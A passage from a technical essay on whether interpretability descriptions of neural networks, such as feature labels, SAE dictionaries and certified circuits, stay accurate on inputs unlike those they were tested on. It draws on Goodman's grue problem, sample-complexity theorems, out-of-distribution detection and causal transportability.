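Aaronson and colleagues answer Goodman by counting features, which in their paper means separate aspects of an input, not states inside a network. They assume the world comes to us already divided into these aspects, and prefer hypotheses that depend on as few of them as possible. If the features are the time and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire, the green hypothesis depends only on the kind of stone, while the grue hypothesis also depends on the time.

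They also prove when such a preference pays off. Suppose that inputs have $n$ aspects and that the true rule uses at most $k$ of them. Let $v$ measure how flexible the rules under consideration are for any given $k$ aspects, and let $C$ be a constant. After at least

$$m = C\,\frac{v + k \log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

random examples, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Every rule that uses at most $k$ aspects and fits all the examples will be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. The number of aspects matters little, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles the term $k \log n$. The new inputs can be very different from the old ones, but their distribution must match on every aspect that either the true rule or the chosen rule uses.

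For the two networks, the true rule is what the state really does, and the chosen rule is the researchers' account of it. In network A, neither rule uses $r$, so the account carries over to Morse code. In network B, the true rule uses $r$, which was 0 in every test and is now 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the account carries over. A simple account is therefore safe if the network itself is simple in the relevant way, but whether the network is simple in that way is what the researchers were trying to find out.

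The theorem has a version for distributions that match only roughly. If everything involving the relevant aspects is at most ten times as common in the new inputs as in the tests, researchers need somewhat more than ten times as many examples. If something common in the new inputs never occurred in the tests, no number of examples is enough.

A network would have to learn an exception like the one in network B, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce an exception for a kind of input that never occurs in it. But a language model's training data is usually far more varied than the texts used to test one of its features. An input that no interpretability researcher has tried may have been common enough in training for the model to learn special treatment for it. Aaronson and colleagues also note that odd rules can be easy to learn. If the top-left pixel is red in every training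 photograph of a cat or dog, a network could learn a rule that swaps the two labels whenever that pixel is yellow. This rule fits the training data as well as the ordinary one and is nearly as easy for a network to represent.

Counting aspects doesn't help when two labels are equally simple. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training texts mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model use the masculine "el" in Spanish. It might respond to doctors or to men, and each label uses just one aspect of the input. The difference matters because a model that writes "el" for any doctor is biased. Lee and colleagues conclude that we can choose between the labels only by testing their different predictions on new inputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

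Whether a rule is sparse also depends on the axes. A rule that depends on the direction (0.6, 0.8) uses two neurons but only one direction. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to rules that depend only on an input's position within a small subspace, whatever the axes. They call these rules subspace juntas, and the idea fits interpretability features well. However, even for simple rules that split a space in two along one direction, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions rather than to its logarithm. A rule that depends on a single direction can also still be complex. If we can choose the direction, a rule that switches on and off at every whole number along it can match any pattern of answers on arbitrarily large sets of examples.

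This extension doesn't fully answer Goodman, because translating "green" into "grue" is not a rotation of the axes. The reply still needs the assumption that some ways of dividing up the world are privileged. For neural networks, the corresponding assumption would be that the network's own computation uses directions in a simple way.

### Signs that an input is outside the range

Physicists can sometimes estimate where a theory will fail before it does. The weights of a small network can reveal such a limit exactly. Suppose that $c$ is another internal state and that

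$$\text{score} = d - \max(0,\; d + c - 3)$$

A small increase in $d$ raises the score by the same amount while $d + c$ is below 3, and has no effect above 3. Someone who reads the weights knows this before $d + c$ has exceeded 3 on any input. But this limit applies to internal states, so she still has to work out which texts push $d + c$ past it. A large model has a huge number of such thresholds, and they depend on one another across many layers.

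An SAE's reconstruction error is much easier to compute. If the SAE reconstructs the activations for a new input badly, its dictionary is missing something about them, so it seems reasonable to trust its labels less on that input.

The two imagined networks show how this check can mislead. When the input describes the bridge in Morse code, both networks have the state $d = 1$ and $g = 1$. An SAE with an entry only for $d$ rebuilds this as $d = 1$ and $g = 0$, for a squared error of 1. This error is a useful warning for network B but a false alarm for network A. An SAE that also has an entry for $g$ rebuilds the state perfectly and gives no warning, even for B. Since the activations are the same in both networks, no check that uses only the activations at this layer could show whether the role of $d$ has changed. Researchers would have to look at later layers or intervene.

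Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detect unfamiliar images by their SAE activations rather than by reconstruction error. They train SAEs on several layers of an image classifier to minimize reconstruction error, then compute the average SAE activations over the training images for each class and layer. For a new image, they measure the cosine similarity between its SAE activations at each layer and the average for the class the classifier chose. They classify the image as unfamiliar if the average similarity across layers is too low.

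They tested the method on eight collections of unfamiliar images. With a vision transformer, an unfamiliar image had a lower score than a familiar one 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method missed 26.4% of unfamiliar ones. With an older type of network, ResNet-50, the figures were 89.6% and 30.5%.

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. With the vision transformer, the method missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs. It missed 83.8% of SSB-Hard, a collection of new categories that resemble the familiar ones. The method is weakest on these similar categories, where researchers might need it most because a feature's label could easily be wrong.

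Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model label each SAE feature using the 25 training images that activated it most. The active features' labels tended to fit familiar images but fit unfamiliar ones less well, which is direct evidence that labels become less accurate outside the data that produced them. But this evidence concerns only when features are active, and a feature can have the same effect on the output even when the image is unfamiliar.

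Chou and colleagues looked for signs in whole networks that they would do poorly on new classes. A network's internal states for all images of one class form a cloud of points, and they measured the shapes of these clouds using only familiar images. Networks whose clouds had a lower effective dimension, roughly the number of directions relevant to telling the classes apart, tended to do worse on new classes.

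They then compared two published versions of each of 20 standard image classifiers. The newer version was always more accurate on familiar images. But where the older version scored higher on effective dimension and on a related measure called utility, it also tended to do better on new datasets. So measurements on familiar inputs can sometimes predict that a network will generalize badly. The prediction applies to the whole network, though, and does not show which features' labels will fail or on which inputs.

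### What Certified Circuits guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start with a set of examples of one concept, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and any method for finding circuits. They delete each example with a fixed probability $p$, find a circuit from those that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component belongs to the certified circuit if they can be 99.9% confident that it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of such runs.

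The guarantee comes from counting how many runs a change to the examples could affect. Suppose someone replaces $s$ of them. A run that happens to delete all $s$ comes out the same as before, and this has probability $p^s$. At worst, the component disappears from all the other runs. It still appears in more than half of them if

$$\tau - (1 - p^s) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For photographs, the researchers used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$. The component is guaranteed to keep 55% of the runs after one replacement but only 31% after two, so the guarantee covers one change among 50 photographs. For prompts to GPT-2, they used a $p$ of 0.95 or 0.99, and the guarantee covered between 8 and 59 changes among 100 prompts. These larger numbers are less impressive than they look because, at $p = 0.99$, a run uses one prompt on average, so most runs include no changed prompts.

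Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by such edits, but their proof shows only that each component keeps a majority of the runs, which may be less than the share it needed for certification. More importantly, the guarantee covers only which circuit the procedure finds when the set of examples changes. It does not cover what the circuit does on new inputs, so it does not guarantee an accurate range.

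Their evidence about new inputs comes from ordinary experiments. They found circuits for 100 classes of photographs in the image classifier ResNet-101, then removed everything else from the network. On familiar photographs, certified circuits gave the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the whole network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that fool standard classifiers, certified circuits were right 94% of the time, uncertified circuits 60%, and the whole network 7%.

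A circuit that is right 94% of the time cannot faithfully describe a network that is right 7% of the time. Each circuit's test used only pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100% on crocodiles. The crocodile circuit may well contain states that respond to crocodiles in unusual photographs, but other states in the whole network usually outweigh them on these photographs. The certified circuit could therefore contain a real cause whose normal effect is much weaker than the test suggests.

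When Anani and colleagues repeated their circuit search on unfamiliar photographs, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than uncertified circuits did. This suggests that certification favours components that matter for a class in several kinds of photograph. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely for both types of circuit.

Anani and colleagues cite work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who use formal verification to prove that a given circuit stays faithful to its network under small changes to an input image. This is the right kind of guarantee for stating a range of inputs accurately, but the method works only on small models, and the guarantee does not cover a change as large as that from a photograph to a sketch.

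### Carrying a causal claim to new inputs

Statisticians face a similar problem when they want to apply the results of a medical trial to a different population. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out conditions under which a causal effect carries over, which they call transportability. In a simple case, we know the effect for each kind of patient and how common each kind is in the new population:

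$$\text{new average effect} = \sum_z (\text{effect on kind } z) \times (\text{share of kind } z \text{ in the new population})$$

Suppose steering a feature works on 90% of prose prompts and 40% of prompts containing computer code. In a test set with nine prose prompts for every one with code, it works 85% of the time. If users send 20% prose and 80% code, we should expect it to work 50% of the time. We can calculate this without a new experiment, as long as the prompts of each kind resemble those in the test.

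One of the hardest conditions is that the mechanism must be the same in every population. This may not hold in medicine, but neural networks meet it automatically because a network's weights are the same for all its users. However, the formula needs an effect for every kind of input, and the researchers in the imagined example have no number for Morse code. They also have to divide the inputs into the right kinds. If they treated all English text as one kind and the feature behaved differently in questions, their prediction would fail for users who ask more questions.

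Joshi and colleagues think unexamined assumptions of this sort explain why edits to a model often fail on new prompts. They leave open whether the conditions for transportability can predict such failures before anyone makes the edit.

### Different descriptions for different inputs

If one description is accurate only on some inputs, researchers can use another for the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) did this with GPT-2 Small, which they trained to add three numbers and to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not True and False)". For each task, they wrote several simple causal models of what one layer might represent. In one model of addition, the layer represents the sum of the first two numbers.

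At the layers Pîslar and colleagues chose to analyse, no single model was accurate on every input. Earlier researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which a model was perfectly accurate, but Pîslar and colleagues considered this too rigid because one failed intervention counts as total failure. They instead divided the inputs among several models, so that each reached a chosen accuracy under interchange interventions on its own share. They assigned the remaining inputs to a trivial model, which is always accurate because it specifies no intermediate steps.

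When the researchers required perfect accuracy, no single model covered more than about half of the 64 possible logical expressions. One pair of models together covered 75%. In one of these models, the layer represents the first truth value, and in the other it represents that value after any negation. Another pair covered 88%. When the researchers required only 80% accuracy, every model covered all 64 expressions, alone or combined with another. As with Galileo's law, the size of the range over which a model is accurate depends on how much error we allow.

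This method measures the range of inputs on which a model is accurate instead of assuming it, but it cannot predict that range beyond the inputs tested. Dividing up the addition problems required interventions between every pair of 1,000 inputs, nearly a million in total. An algorithm then grouped the inputs on which a model did well. These groups may not follow a rule that people could apply to a new input.

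A description with different parts for different inputs is also somewhat like "grue". With enough parts it could fit almost any results, and Pîslar and colleagues' measures do not penalize extra parts. But such a description is sometimes correct. In network B, for example, $d$ raises the score except in Morse code, where $d$ lowers it.

In that case both parts of the description are about the same state, so "the bridge feature" can still refer to $d$. But in Pîslar and colleagues' combined models, each of the simple models has its own subspace of the network's activations, so a name such as "the state that carries the intermediate result" could refer to one subspace for some expressions and to another for the rest.
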